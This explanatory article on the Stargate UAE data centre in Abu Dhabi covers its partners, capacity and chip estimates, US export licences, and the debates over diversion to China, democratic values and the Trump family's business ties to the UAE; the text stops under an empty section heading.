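# Stargate UAE: the OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and G42 data centre in Abu Dhabi

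## Background and the announcement of 22 May 2025

Stargate UAE is an AI data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. Two American companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Oracle (a database and cloud company), are to operate it. The three companies announced the project on 22 May 2025 with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and said they expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. On 23 November 2026, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, still listed the site as under construction with 0 megawatts in operation, although its latest satellite image was then a year old.

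### Gigawatts, chips and licences

The industry measures AI data centres by electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI counts only IT power, the electricity available to the computers, and excludes cooling and other overhead. The partners did not specify on 22 May whether their figure included this overhead, so the site could draw somewhat more power than they announced.

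Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One H100 performs about two thousand trillion simple (8-bit) operations a second. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $7.6 billion, and the full gigawatt to hold about 2 million at $37.9 billion. Computing power would rise eightfold while electrical power rises fivefold, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips that perform more operations per watt. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* put the likely number of Nvidia chips in the first phase at 100,000. This agrees with Epoch AI's figure if each new chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

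Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the power capacity of frontier data centres to that of small countries. Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the whole campus could consume as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Stargate UAE alone would consume about a twentieth of that demand.

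Abu Dhabi needed US approval to buy the chips, because Nvidia is an American company and the US government controls where its most capable products go. In 2025 a shipment to the UAE needed an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send controlled chips to a named buyer abroad. Washington designed these controls mainly to keep advanced chips from China, so the worry with a country such as the UAE is diversion, meaning that the buyer might pass the chips, or remote access to them, to users the licence does not allow. The New Arab noted when the project became public that the United States had restricted the UAE's access to advanced technology before.

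### G42, MGX and the original Stargate

Much of that American worry concerned G42. The company, founded in 2018, has businesses in cloud computing, health care, satellites and data analytics. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In 2023 US officials raised concerns about G42's use of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and about its dealings with other Chinese firms. G42 promised to phase out the Huawei equipment, and in February 2024 it said it had sold its investments in China. Two months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

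Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had experience of building data centres, but none close to the size of Stargate UAE. When G42 acquired it in 2020 from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, Khazna ran three data centres with a combined capacity of 40 megawatts. Its largest project in 2024 was a 100-megawatt centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the north-east.

The other Emirati institution involved is MGX, an AI investment company that the Abu Dhabi government set up in March 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX as well. Its vice-chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala and sits on G42's board.

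Abu Dhabi was already backing Stargate through its investment firm MGX four months before the UAE site was announced. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described Stargate as a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and to start deploying $100 billion immediately. The initial equity funders were SoftBank (the Japanese investment group), OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Press reports put MGX's contribution at $7 billion, the same as Oracle's, compared with $19 billion each from SoftBank and OpenAI.

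The $500 billion was a planned investment, and only part of what it was meant to fund has been built. In 2026 Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, judged the plan "more than pure ambition", with construction under way around the country and enough time left to finish by 2029. But it also noted that plans can change after construction begins, as they did when OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Texas, the site of the first Stargate campus.

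In January 2025 OpenAI used the name "Stargate" for a company that would build in the United States. By the Abu Dhabi announcement in May, it was using the name for its "AI infrastructure platform", with sites to come around the world. The Abu Dhabi project's name therefore doesn't indicate who owns it. In their statements of 22 May, neither OpenAI nor its partners said that the American joint venture had a share in the new cluster.

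### The offer to governments

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) extended the idea to other countries under the name OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments in coordination with the US government. The company said that many countries had asked for Stargates of their own. Its offer had five parts:

- OpenAI would help to build data centres inside the partner country, so that the country could keep control of its data and local industries could grow up around the computing.
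- It would provide citizens with a customised ChatGPT, adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services.
- It would go on developing security and safety controls for its models, including the physical security of the data centres.
- It would raise a national start-up fund together with the country, from local capital and its own.
- The partner country, for its part, would invest in expanding the global Stargate project.

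Unlike the other items, the last is something the government pays in order to take part. OpenAI justified this payment as a way to maintain "US-led AI leadership", and set a goal of ten projects with individual countries or regions as a first phase. It also presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", meaning, for example, that people decide for themselves how they use the technology, companies compete freely, and governments are kept from using it "to amass control". One of the main objections to the deal was that the first partner was a federation of hereditary monarchies.

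### The campus agreement of 15 May 2025

A week later, President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where he and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a far larger project, the UAE–US AI Campus. The project was based on a new framework between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would have 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 would build it and operate it with several US companies.

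Some of these details are uncertain. The department announced "breaking ground" on a first 1-gigawatt data centre that day, but Epoch AI dates the first clearing of land to 9 June. Reports also differ on the area, which The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gave as 19.2 square kilometres. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), cited unnamed sources as saying that the later parts of the campus would probably be spread across several places around the country instead of being built on a single site.

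The most important term for Washington concerned who could use the computing. The two governments agreed to tighten "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which establish who is renting a provider's machines, and reserved the computing for approved cloud service providers and US hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres. This matters for diversion because, if American cloud companies control the machines, a Chinese customer would have to get past their checks, and those companies are subject to US law wherever their computers are. How much protection this gives depends on who approves the other cloud providers and how strictly, and the department did not set out a procedure when it announced the rule.

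According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips and other advanced US technology.

### The terms of 22 May

The partners announced Stargate UAE under that name on 22 May 2025. The main accounts of the terms are OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* and the partners' joint statement, which SoftBank Group published as *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). OpenAI described the deal as "dual investments", one in Abu Dhabi and one in the United States.

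The investment in Abu Dhabi was the 1-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts "expected to go live in 2026". Neither account gave a date for the other 800 megawatts. According to The National, in *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 said in October 2025 that it expected the full gigawatt in three years, in five phases. The 2026 date is imprecise because the people involved described it differently. OpenAI wrote "go live", Cisco wrote of capacity "to be delivered", and Mr Al Mubarak of Mubadala later promised that the first phase would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. Capacity could count as delivered once the building is finished and has power and cooling, but it could count as live only once chips are installed and doing work.

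The partners were much less specific about the American half. OpenAI promised "UAE investment into U.S. Stargate infrastructure" but gave no sum, investor or timetable. The joint statement's wording was weaker: "UAE entities" would expand their investments in American digital infrastructure, "in projects such as Stargate U.S.", so the UAE could keep its promise by investing in some other American data centre. OpenAI also mentioned the UAE's pledge, made earlier in 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but did not make clear whether money for Stargate would be part of that pledge or additional to it.

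MGX, a founding investor in Stargate, is the most likely source of the American investment, though neither OpenAI nor the joint statement named it. If it is the investor, Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the company building the cluster in Abu Dhabi and the fund that would put Emirati money into the American sites. He is also national security adviser to the state that promised to prevent diversion. Mr Al Mubarak has a seat at both companies too. The "dual investments" would therefore be closer to one decision by a small circle in Abu Dhabi than to separate deals that each had to make sense to its own investors. This may make the promises easier to keep, since so few people have to agree. But outsiders could not treat the Emirati money in US Stargate as an independent judgement that Stargate is a good investment, because access to chips for G42 was part of the return.

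OpenAI also promised that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", which it explained as giving people across the country "the ability to access OpenAI's technology". Some press accounts misread this as a promise of free subscriptions. IEEE ComSoc, for instance, reported in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* that everyone would get an enhanced version of ChatGPT free of charge.

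The most widely circulated claim was OpenAI's statement that Stargate UAE had the potential to provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, "reaching up to half the world's population". The figure comes from the campus agreement. On 15 May the U.S. Department of Commerce had written that American hyperscalers could use the 5-gigawatt campus to offer "latency-friendly" services to the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Latency is the delay between a request and its answer. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a distance of 3,200 kilometres adds about 16 milliseconds each way, which a person chatting with an AI model would not notice. The claim is reasonable as geography and physics, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those people a gigawatt could serve or how many would become customers. OpenAI had also taken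 a claim made a week earlier about the whole campus and applied it to a cluster one fifth its size. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was still making a version of the claim in October 2026, when he spoke of about four billion people. EconoTimes, in *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, observed that the press report of his remarks gave no method for the estimate.

The Abu Dhabi deal partly matches the offer of 7 May. It includes the data centre, a form of ChatGPT for the population and the investment in Stargate, which OpenAI now specified as American. The national start-up fund does not appear in either account, and OpenAI did not repeat its promise to customise ChatGPT for the country.

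### The division of work

The joint statement described the roles of nearly all the partners. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, its newest product at the time, which combine its general-purpose processors with its Blackwell AI chips. Khazna, which does the construction for G42, was not mentioned in May.

Cisco, the American network equipment maker, provides the connections between the machines and part of the security. The partners referred to "zero-trust" security, in which no user or device gains access merely by being inside the network. Cisco's role later grew, and Fierce Network, in *Cisco and G42 deepen tech partnership for AI in the UAE*, described it as the technology integrator for G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a set of compliance and security rules that G42 adopted to prevent advanced computing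 from being accessed or transferred without authorisation.

SoftBank was the only partner named without a specific task. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said only that SoftBank was "proud to support the UAE's leap forward". SoftBank was responsible for financing the American Stargate, but nobody said on 22 May that it would do the same in Abu Dhabi. When Reuters asked the partners about the project in September 2026, SoftBank declined to comment.

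### What was binding and what was left open

OpenAI wrote of an "agreement" and of "launching" Stargate UAE. Cisco (2025) was more exact, stating that its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, had signed a memorandum of understanding with G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties intend and leaves enforceable obligations to later contracts. Cisco's wording fits that reading, since it wrote that the memorandum "envisions the construction" of a data centre with a "target capacity" of 1 gigawatt. Its legal notice also warned investors that its predictions, including the "consummation" of its plans in the UAE, might prove wrong. Listed companies routinely include such warnings, so the notice is no sign of private doubt. Still, none of the three public accounts of 22 May contains a commitment that would oblige a partner to build, buy or pay for anything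 by a given date. The partners could not have promised the chips on their own authority, because these needed US licences, and the approval for G42 came only in November 2025.

The most obvious omission from the announcement was the cluster's cost, which neither OpenAI nor the joint statement gave. The $30 billion figure comes from a September 2026 Reuters report, and the $37.9 billion figure is Epoch AI's projection. The two are close enough to establish the order of magnitude, but Reuters did not break its figure down, and the difference could come from whether the Reuters figure covers all the chips.

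The partners also did not say who would own the chips, which make up much of the value of an AI data centre. They said Nvidia would "supply" them but named no buyer. "Built by G42" could mean that G42 pays for everything and rents the computing to the operators, or that it puts up the buildings and Oracle installs its own machines. Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner and OpenAI the user. Ownership matters for the licences because Oracle is an American company, whereas if G42 owns the chips, the US government has to trust an Emirati company with the hardware, and its control over later use depends on the conditions it attaches to the licence.

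The public statements name different users for the capacity. On 15 May the two governments had reserved the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. A week later Cisco described its equipment as being for "OpenAI workloads". In the joint statement Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the platform would let "every UAE government agency and commercial institution" connect their data to the most advanced AI models. These statements can all be true if the reservation applies to the companies that run the machines, not their customers. Oracle would then hold the capacity as a cloud provider, OpenAI would run its models on it, and an Emirati ministry would pay to use those models without controlling the chips.

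*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Abu Dhabi officials were using OpenAI's models, run in data centres inside the UAE, to help check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. At the same time, Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools. But in May 2025 the partners did not explain how they would divide the gigawatt of capacity among such local customers, OpenAI's own needs and the half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles.

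## Reactions and objections since the announcement

### The story about free ChatGPT Plus

In its announcement of Stargate UAE, OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It didn't mention a price or ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and people in the UAE could already use the free version. Yet one of the first claims to spread about the project was that every resident of the country would get Plus free. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported on launch day that the Emirates would secure Plus subscriptions for the entire population. In the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* (Brown, 2025) attributed a similar promise of a free "enhanced version" to OpenAI itself.

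Other outlets were correcting the story within days. Khaleej Times (2025) traced it to that one sentence in OpenAI's release. heise online's *ChatGPT Plus for everyone* called the story an apparent hoax and cited the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, which expected ChatGPT to reach people through government apps, schools and health services.

"Hoax" is probably too strong a word for the early reports of free ChatGPT Plus for everyone in the UAE. On 27 May, Combs (2025) cited a source familiar with the country's AI strategy in *OpenAI and UAE in talks for free ChatGPT Plus for all*, who said that the two sides were negotiating such an offer but had no final deal. OpenAI declined to comment. Some of the early reports may therefore have presented an item under negotiation as a settled term. At the list price, Plus for ten million people would cost $2.4 billion a year, nearly a third of what Epoch AI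 expects the first 200 megawatts to cost.

The next day, Emirates 24|7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the agreement did not include free individual subscriptions. Better evidence came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a "world's first partnership" in Malta to offer Plus to all of a country's citizens, who get a free year after completing a course on AI. OpenAI would hardly have called this the first if the UAE already had the same offer.

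### Diversion to China

The worry that G42 might pass American technology to China is older than the project, and Republicans raised it before Democrats made it their main complaint about the deal. In July 2024 Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committees on foreign affairs and on China, asked the Biden administration for an intelligence assessment of Microsoft's investment in G42. They wanted it before the companies reached the stage of transferring restricted chips and model weights, the learned numbers needed to run an AI model (The Japan Times, 2024). In their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, they noted that the UAE's president had just been to Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI there.

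G42's past links to China make the objection much stronger. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), the company held stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. US intelligence agencies also learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The writer, who supports chip controls on China, included the allegation despite having just returned from a trip sponsored by the UAE's embassy.

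There is also some doubt about how fully G42 cut its ties with China. *American National Security for Sale*, published by Senate Banking Committee Democrats in June 2026, cited a Bloomberg report that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. If so, at least some of the holdings G42 gave up stayed in Abu Dhabi.

In May 2025 eight Democratic senators, led by Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, asked the administration to reconsider its chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They objected that the deals had no "clear and enforceable protections" against China getting the technology. The Commerce Department had just withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to both countries. The senators called the combined effect of the withdrawal and the deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, according to Export Compliance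 Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025).

The project's defenders reply that American companies will run the machines, that these companies must check their customers, and that G42 has removed its Huawei equipment. The Commerce Department said the data centre would meet "robust US security standards", according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). Some Emirati organisations went further than Washington required. The technology blog Interconnected found that they had asked their engineers not to use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

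The strength of these replies depends on how the technology might leak. Smuggling is the easiest to police, because an inspector can count the chips in a known building. Renting the chips through a front company is harder to detect, so it matters a good deal that OpenAI and Oracle, rather than G42, are due to operate the cluster. But American operators offer less protection against know-how leaking through G42's staff and business contacts. In an August 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had intercepted communications showing that China hoped to use G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. The reported communications don't show that G42 cooperated.

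Warren wrote because the Commerce Department had given G42 licence-free access to advanced chips the month before, reportedly against the advice of its own staff. She pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country in the same favoured export group, belongs to none of the international export-control regimes. Her complaint is also relevant to the defence of the project, because a licence was one way Washington could have enforced customer checks.

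Inspection results, the list of customers and the intelligence behind the Huawei allegation would settle much of this dispute, but none of these is public. The conditions on G42's first chip approval would also help, and in January 2026 even a supporter of the deal was asking the government to publish them.

### Computing and model weights abroad

Some critics would object even if nothing ever reached China. In May 2025 seven Democrats, among them Senators Jack Reed and Mark Warner and Congressman Jim Himes, said in a joint statement carried by Capitol Releases that they had worked "to ensure the most powerful AI systems are built here". As long as advanced chips are scarce, those that go to Abu Dhabi are chips that an American site cannot use. The Emirati state would also have power over the land, the electricity and the people who enter the building, and Brown reported that G42 would pay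 for the construction. In a dispute with Washington or with OpenAI, all of that would be leverage, although the United States could respond by withholding the next shipment of chips. (The site is also exposed to military attack, which became the more urgent worry in 2026.)

This objection had some Republican support. Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to "countries of concern". The Senate passed an earlier version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) named the UAE as a country of concern.

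Model weights are especially sensitive because anyone who copies them gets the model without having to train it. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI must load its weights onto machines there. Stanciuc reports that Abu Dhabi officials use OpenAI's models in data centres inside the UAE, which means that some weights are in the country, though not necessarily at Stargate UAE.

OpenAI had addressed the problem in a short security note added to its OpenAI for Countries page on 17 May 2025, five days before it announced the project. It promised to protect its models with encryption and security built into the hardware, to guard against insiders as well as hackers, and to let nobody access its models or information systems without its direct approval. It also said it was in contact with the officials who oversee export controls.

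In the note, OpenAI conceded that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and promised to evaluate the risk before each new deployment. It thus reserved the right to keep its most dangerous models out of some data centres, but it didn't say what would disqualify a site and offered no outside check on its decisions. One of the note's guiding principles was to keep "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America", which is close to what the seven Democrats wanted.

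Supporters of the deal think its critics have the strategy backwards. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, made their case as "compute diplomacy". *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the side with more total computing gets smarter models and can deploy them more widely. Soliman argued that the United States should therefore add capacity wherever partners have the means to build it, and that American companies could then serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf. Soliman thought the approval of up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, was modest, because a gigawatt needs roughly 500,000, but that it mattered as a precedent. Soliman also asked for the security requirements to be made public, so that companies would know what they had to meet.

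Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that only two countries can build AI at this scale and that OpenAI wanted to bring as many others as possible "onto the U.S. rails". *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise listed displacing Chinese technology in the Gulf among the American aims.

This argument holds only if the UAE had a real Chinese alternative, which is hard to judge. Soliman doesn't estimate how many comparable chips China could have supplied. The choice is also less clear-cut than the argument implies. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* summarised the views of Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who agreed that the deal forces the UAE to pick a side but expected the Chinese AI already in its surveillance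 systems to stay there for years.

Supporters also say that most of the computing will serve American companies. The framework allowed the UAE about 500,000 advanced chips a year, with roughly a fifth going to G42, according to a Wall Street Journal extract in Law in Action's *How AI Capital Flows to U.A.E*. This split covers all of the country's chip imports, so we can't use it to work out how much of Stargate UAE OpenAI will use itself or how much will go to Emirati customers.

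The promised investment in America answers the charge of offshoring more directly. Brown reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own. Axios described a dollar-for-dollar match and cited a source who put the likely total at $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion on each side. By Epoch AI's estimates, each side's share would roughly cover the first 200 megawatts ($7.6 billion) but fall far short of the full gigawatt ($37.9 billion). If the match is real and the Americans would not have found the money elsewhere, the deal could leave the United States with more computing than it would otherwise have had. The partners have not published an itemised account of the Emirati investments or a breakdown of the Abu Dhabi capacity by user, either of which would show whether it has.

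### "Democratic AI" in a monarchy

OpenAI calls Stargate UAE the first step in a "democratically powered AI network", but the UAE has hereditary rulers. MEA Tech Watch cited Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on the country's repression of dissent, arbitrary detention and lack of independent media. Sherwood News was among the first to point out the mismatch.

The objection has substance because OpenAI's own definition of "democratic AI" rules out government use of AI "to amass control". The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* noted that the UAE already uses facial recognition and other tools to monitor activists and critics. The Senate Banking Democrats cited a New York Times report that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. The definition also calls for a free market, which fits poorly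 with a project whose builder is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Preamble that OpenAI was confusing governments with the people they govern, and that "human rights accrue to humans". If a state doesn't protect free expression, giving it better AI may strengthen its hold over its citizens. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw value in AI that works well in people's own languages, but asked how a company partnered with a state would resist that state's demands.

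Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's main reply in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*. He argued that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal, and called this a bet that "engagement is better than containment". His description is honest, but he concedes most of the objection by implying that the UAE is not yet democratic.

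OpenAI also added a set of principles for OpenAI for Countries to the programme's page on 12 September 2025. On 6 February 2026 it published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a note on adapting ChatGPT to different countries. In the note, OpenAI said it would not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. For its own consumer products, it also said that local versions could change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts", and that ChatGPT would tell users when it had left something out for legal reasons.

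A project in the UAE tested these rules immediately. On the same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. Ordinary residents would keep the global version, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

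OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers products it provides directly to consumers. A version for government use may fall outside it, in which case only the broader ban on severe harms would clearly apply. That ban is the part of OpenAI's rules closest to its own definition, but its effect depends on how well OpenAI can see what a security agency does with the model and how willing it is to cut the agency off.

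Outsiders can check some of this by asking ChatGPT the same political questions in Abu Dhabi and in London and comparing the answers. To assess the government version, they would need to know its instructions, which agencies use it, and what right, if any, OpenAI has to audit or end that use. OpenAI has published none of this information.

### The Trump family's crypto company

The fourth objection concerns the Trump family's business ties to the UAE. The family launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, later President Trump's Middle East envoy. In September 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of the company's Emirati business and the chip agreement. On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had backed a secret $500 million purchase of 49% of World Liberty. Semafor's *UAE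 royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) noted that the purchase came days before Trump's inauguration and months before the United States agreed to sell the UAE advanced chips.

A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the transaction to Weiss for *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026). The buyers reportedly paid half up front, including $187 million to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. Both men attended the launch of Stargate UAE.

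In a second transaction, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin (a digital token with a fixed value of one dollar). The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. The Senate Banking Democrats cited a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

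White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly told Weiss that "there are no conflicts of interest" because the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage. World Liberty said that any link between the investment and the administration's actions on chips was "100% false".

These responses address different accusations. World Liberty denied a bargain, and no public document shows one. There is also some evidence against a bargain, because Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day, so the policy change wasn't limited to the country whose security adviser had bought the stake. Warren's own letter cites a Wall Street Journal article whose headline presented the July 2026 easing as a reward for Emirati support in the war with Iran.

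Even without a bargain, an official has a conflict of interest when he decides on a request from someone who is enriching him or his family, whatever his reasons for the decision. The trust does little to remove the conflict, since the children who manage the assets belong to the family that received the money, and one of them, Eric Trump, co-founded World Liberty. Secrecy about the stake made the conflict worse. When Fortune asked Eric Trump in May 2025, the month of the campus agreement, whether G42 was an investor, he declined to say who the investors were. Members of Congress who were assessing the chip deal that month did not know about the stake.

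In February 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the federal prosecutor in Delaware, where one of the companies behind the purchase was registered. He suggested that the purchase might fall under the Constitution's ban on emoluments, which are payments or other benefits that officials receive from foreign states (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The Senate Banking Democrats followed in June with a list of ten policy actions that had favoured the UAE since the investment, including the chip approvals. The list shows only that these actions came after the investment, and some have other plausible explanations.

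The financial ties were still growing that summer. In August, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon and co-investors also held 49% of the company through which World Liberty was seeking a bank charter. A federal regulator had preliminarily approved the bank a few weeks earlier.

The public facts are enough to establish a conflict of interest. Determining whether the money changed any decision would require internal records of what Mr Witkoff and other officials discussed with Sheikh Tahnoon, and of what the Commerce Department's staff advised before each approval. In her August letter, Warren asked the department for copies of any security analysis it had made before the July decision or, if it had made none, for the reason.

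## Chip licences, power and construction up to February 2026

The agreements of May 2025 did not license any chips, so suppliers still needed export licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. In the department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments agreed to launch a 1-gigawatt data centre and to set up a working group within 30 days, but the text does not specify a number of chips. A separate working group would later decide the security requirements and which chips counted as advanced, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025).

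G42 began building before it had permission to receive the chips. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that the first fifth of the project was on schedule to open in 2026, but that the US had not yet defined its export rules for the most advanced chips.

### The reported quota

The best-known figure in the chip deal, 500,000 chips a year, came from unnamed sources. On 13 May 2025, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that the Trump administration was considering letting the UAE import that many of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centres in the country would get the rest. Two days later, Reuters' sources gave the same numbers and added that the arrangement might last until 2030,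 but that it was still a draft and that opposition to it was growing inside the US government.

Washington had earlier planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Some officials felt that the United States was getting too little in return for the fivefold increase, particularly on China. Others wanted to move faster so that Huawei would not win the business, although Huawei had offered Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips and remote access to better systems in China.

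The quota was a ceiling on future approvals, and G42's share was too small to fill Stargate UAE quickly. Soliman puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, which is five years of G42's allowance. Bloomberg's sources expected later chips to be more powerful, and put G42's total purchases over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or half to three quarters of the 2 million Epoch AI expects in the finished cluster. The project would probably need chips from the American companies' share, most obviously Oracle's, to fill the rest by 2028.

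### Licences for American companies

American companies were also the first to get licences. Microsoft got approval in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips, and planned to use the allowance for GB300s. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), reported this as "more than 60,000" chips. But the A100 dates from 2020, and a GB300-generation processor does about eight times as many 8-bit operations a second. If Microsoft converted the allowance on that basis, it could ship only about 7,500 of the new processors, which would need roughly 15 megawatts.

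In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* reported licences to sell several billion dollars' worth of chips to American customers, including Oracle. G42 got none, and Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* described the decision as a setback for the UAE's ambitions to own and export AI-driven products. The licences may still have helped Stargate UAE, since Oracle is due to operate the site. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, $3 billion of servers and networking would equip about 115 megawatts, more than half of the first phase. Bloomberg did not report how much of the total was Oracle's or which projects the chips were for.

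### The matching investment

A US official told Bloomberg that the October licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States, but would not give either amount. Under the accord, the UAE was to match the value of its chip shipments with investment, dollar for dollar, and the timing of further licences depended partly on its investment plans.

This test differed from the one in the May draft, which required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built at home. A facility similar to the first 200 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, and the servers and networking alone would cost about $5.2 billion. In November Peng Xiao seemed to return to the earlier version when he promised that G42 would "continue to match in the U.S." whatever it built in the UAE (G42, 2025). The company listed sites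 in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York but gave no capacity or cost.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, took a broader view of which investments counted, mentioning energy, chip factories and critical minerals as well as data centres. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, more than two and a half times its annual economic output. As of October 2025 it had not divided the pledge into projects, so outsiders could not check whether the investment matched the chips.

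### The approval for G42

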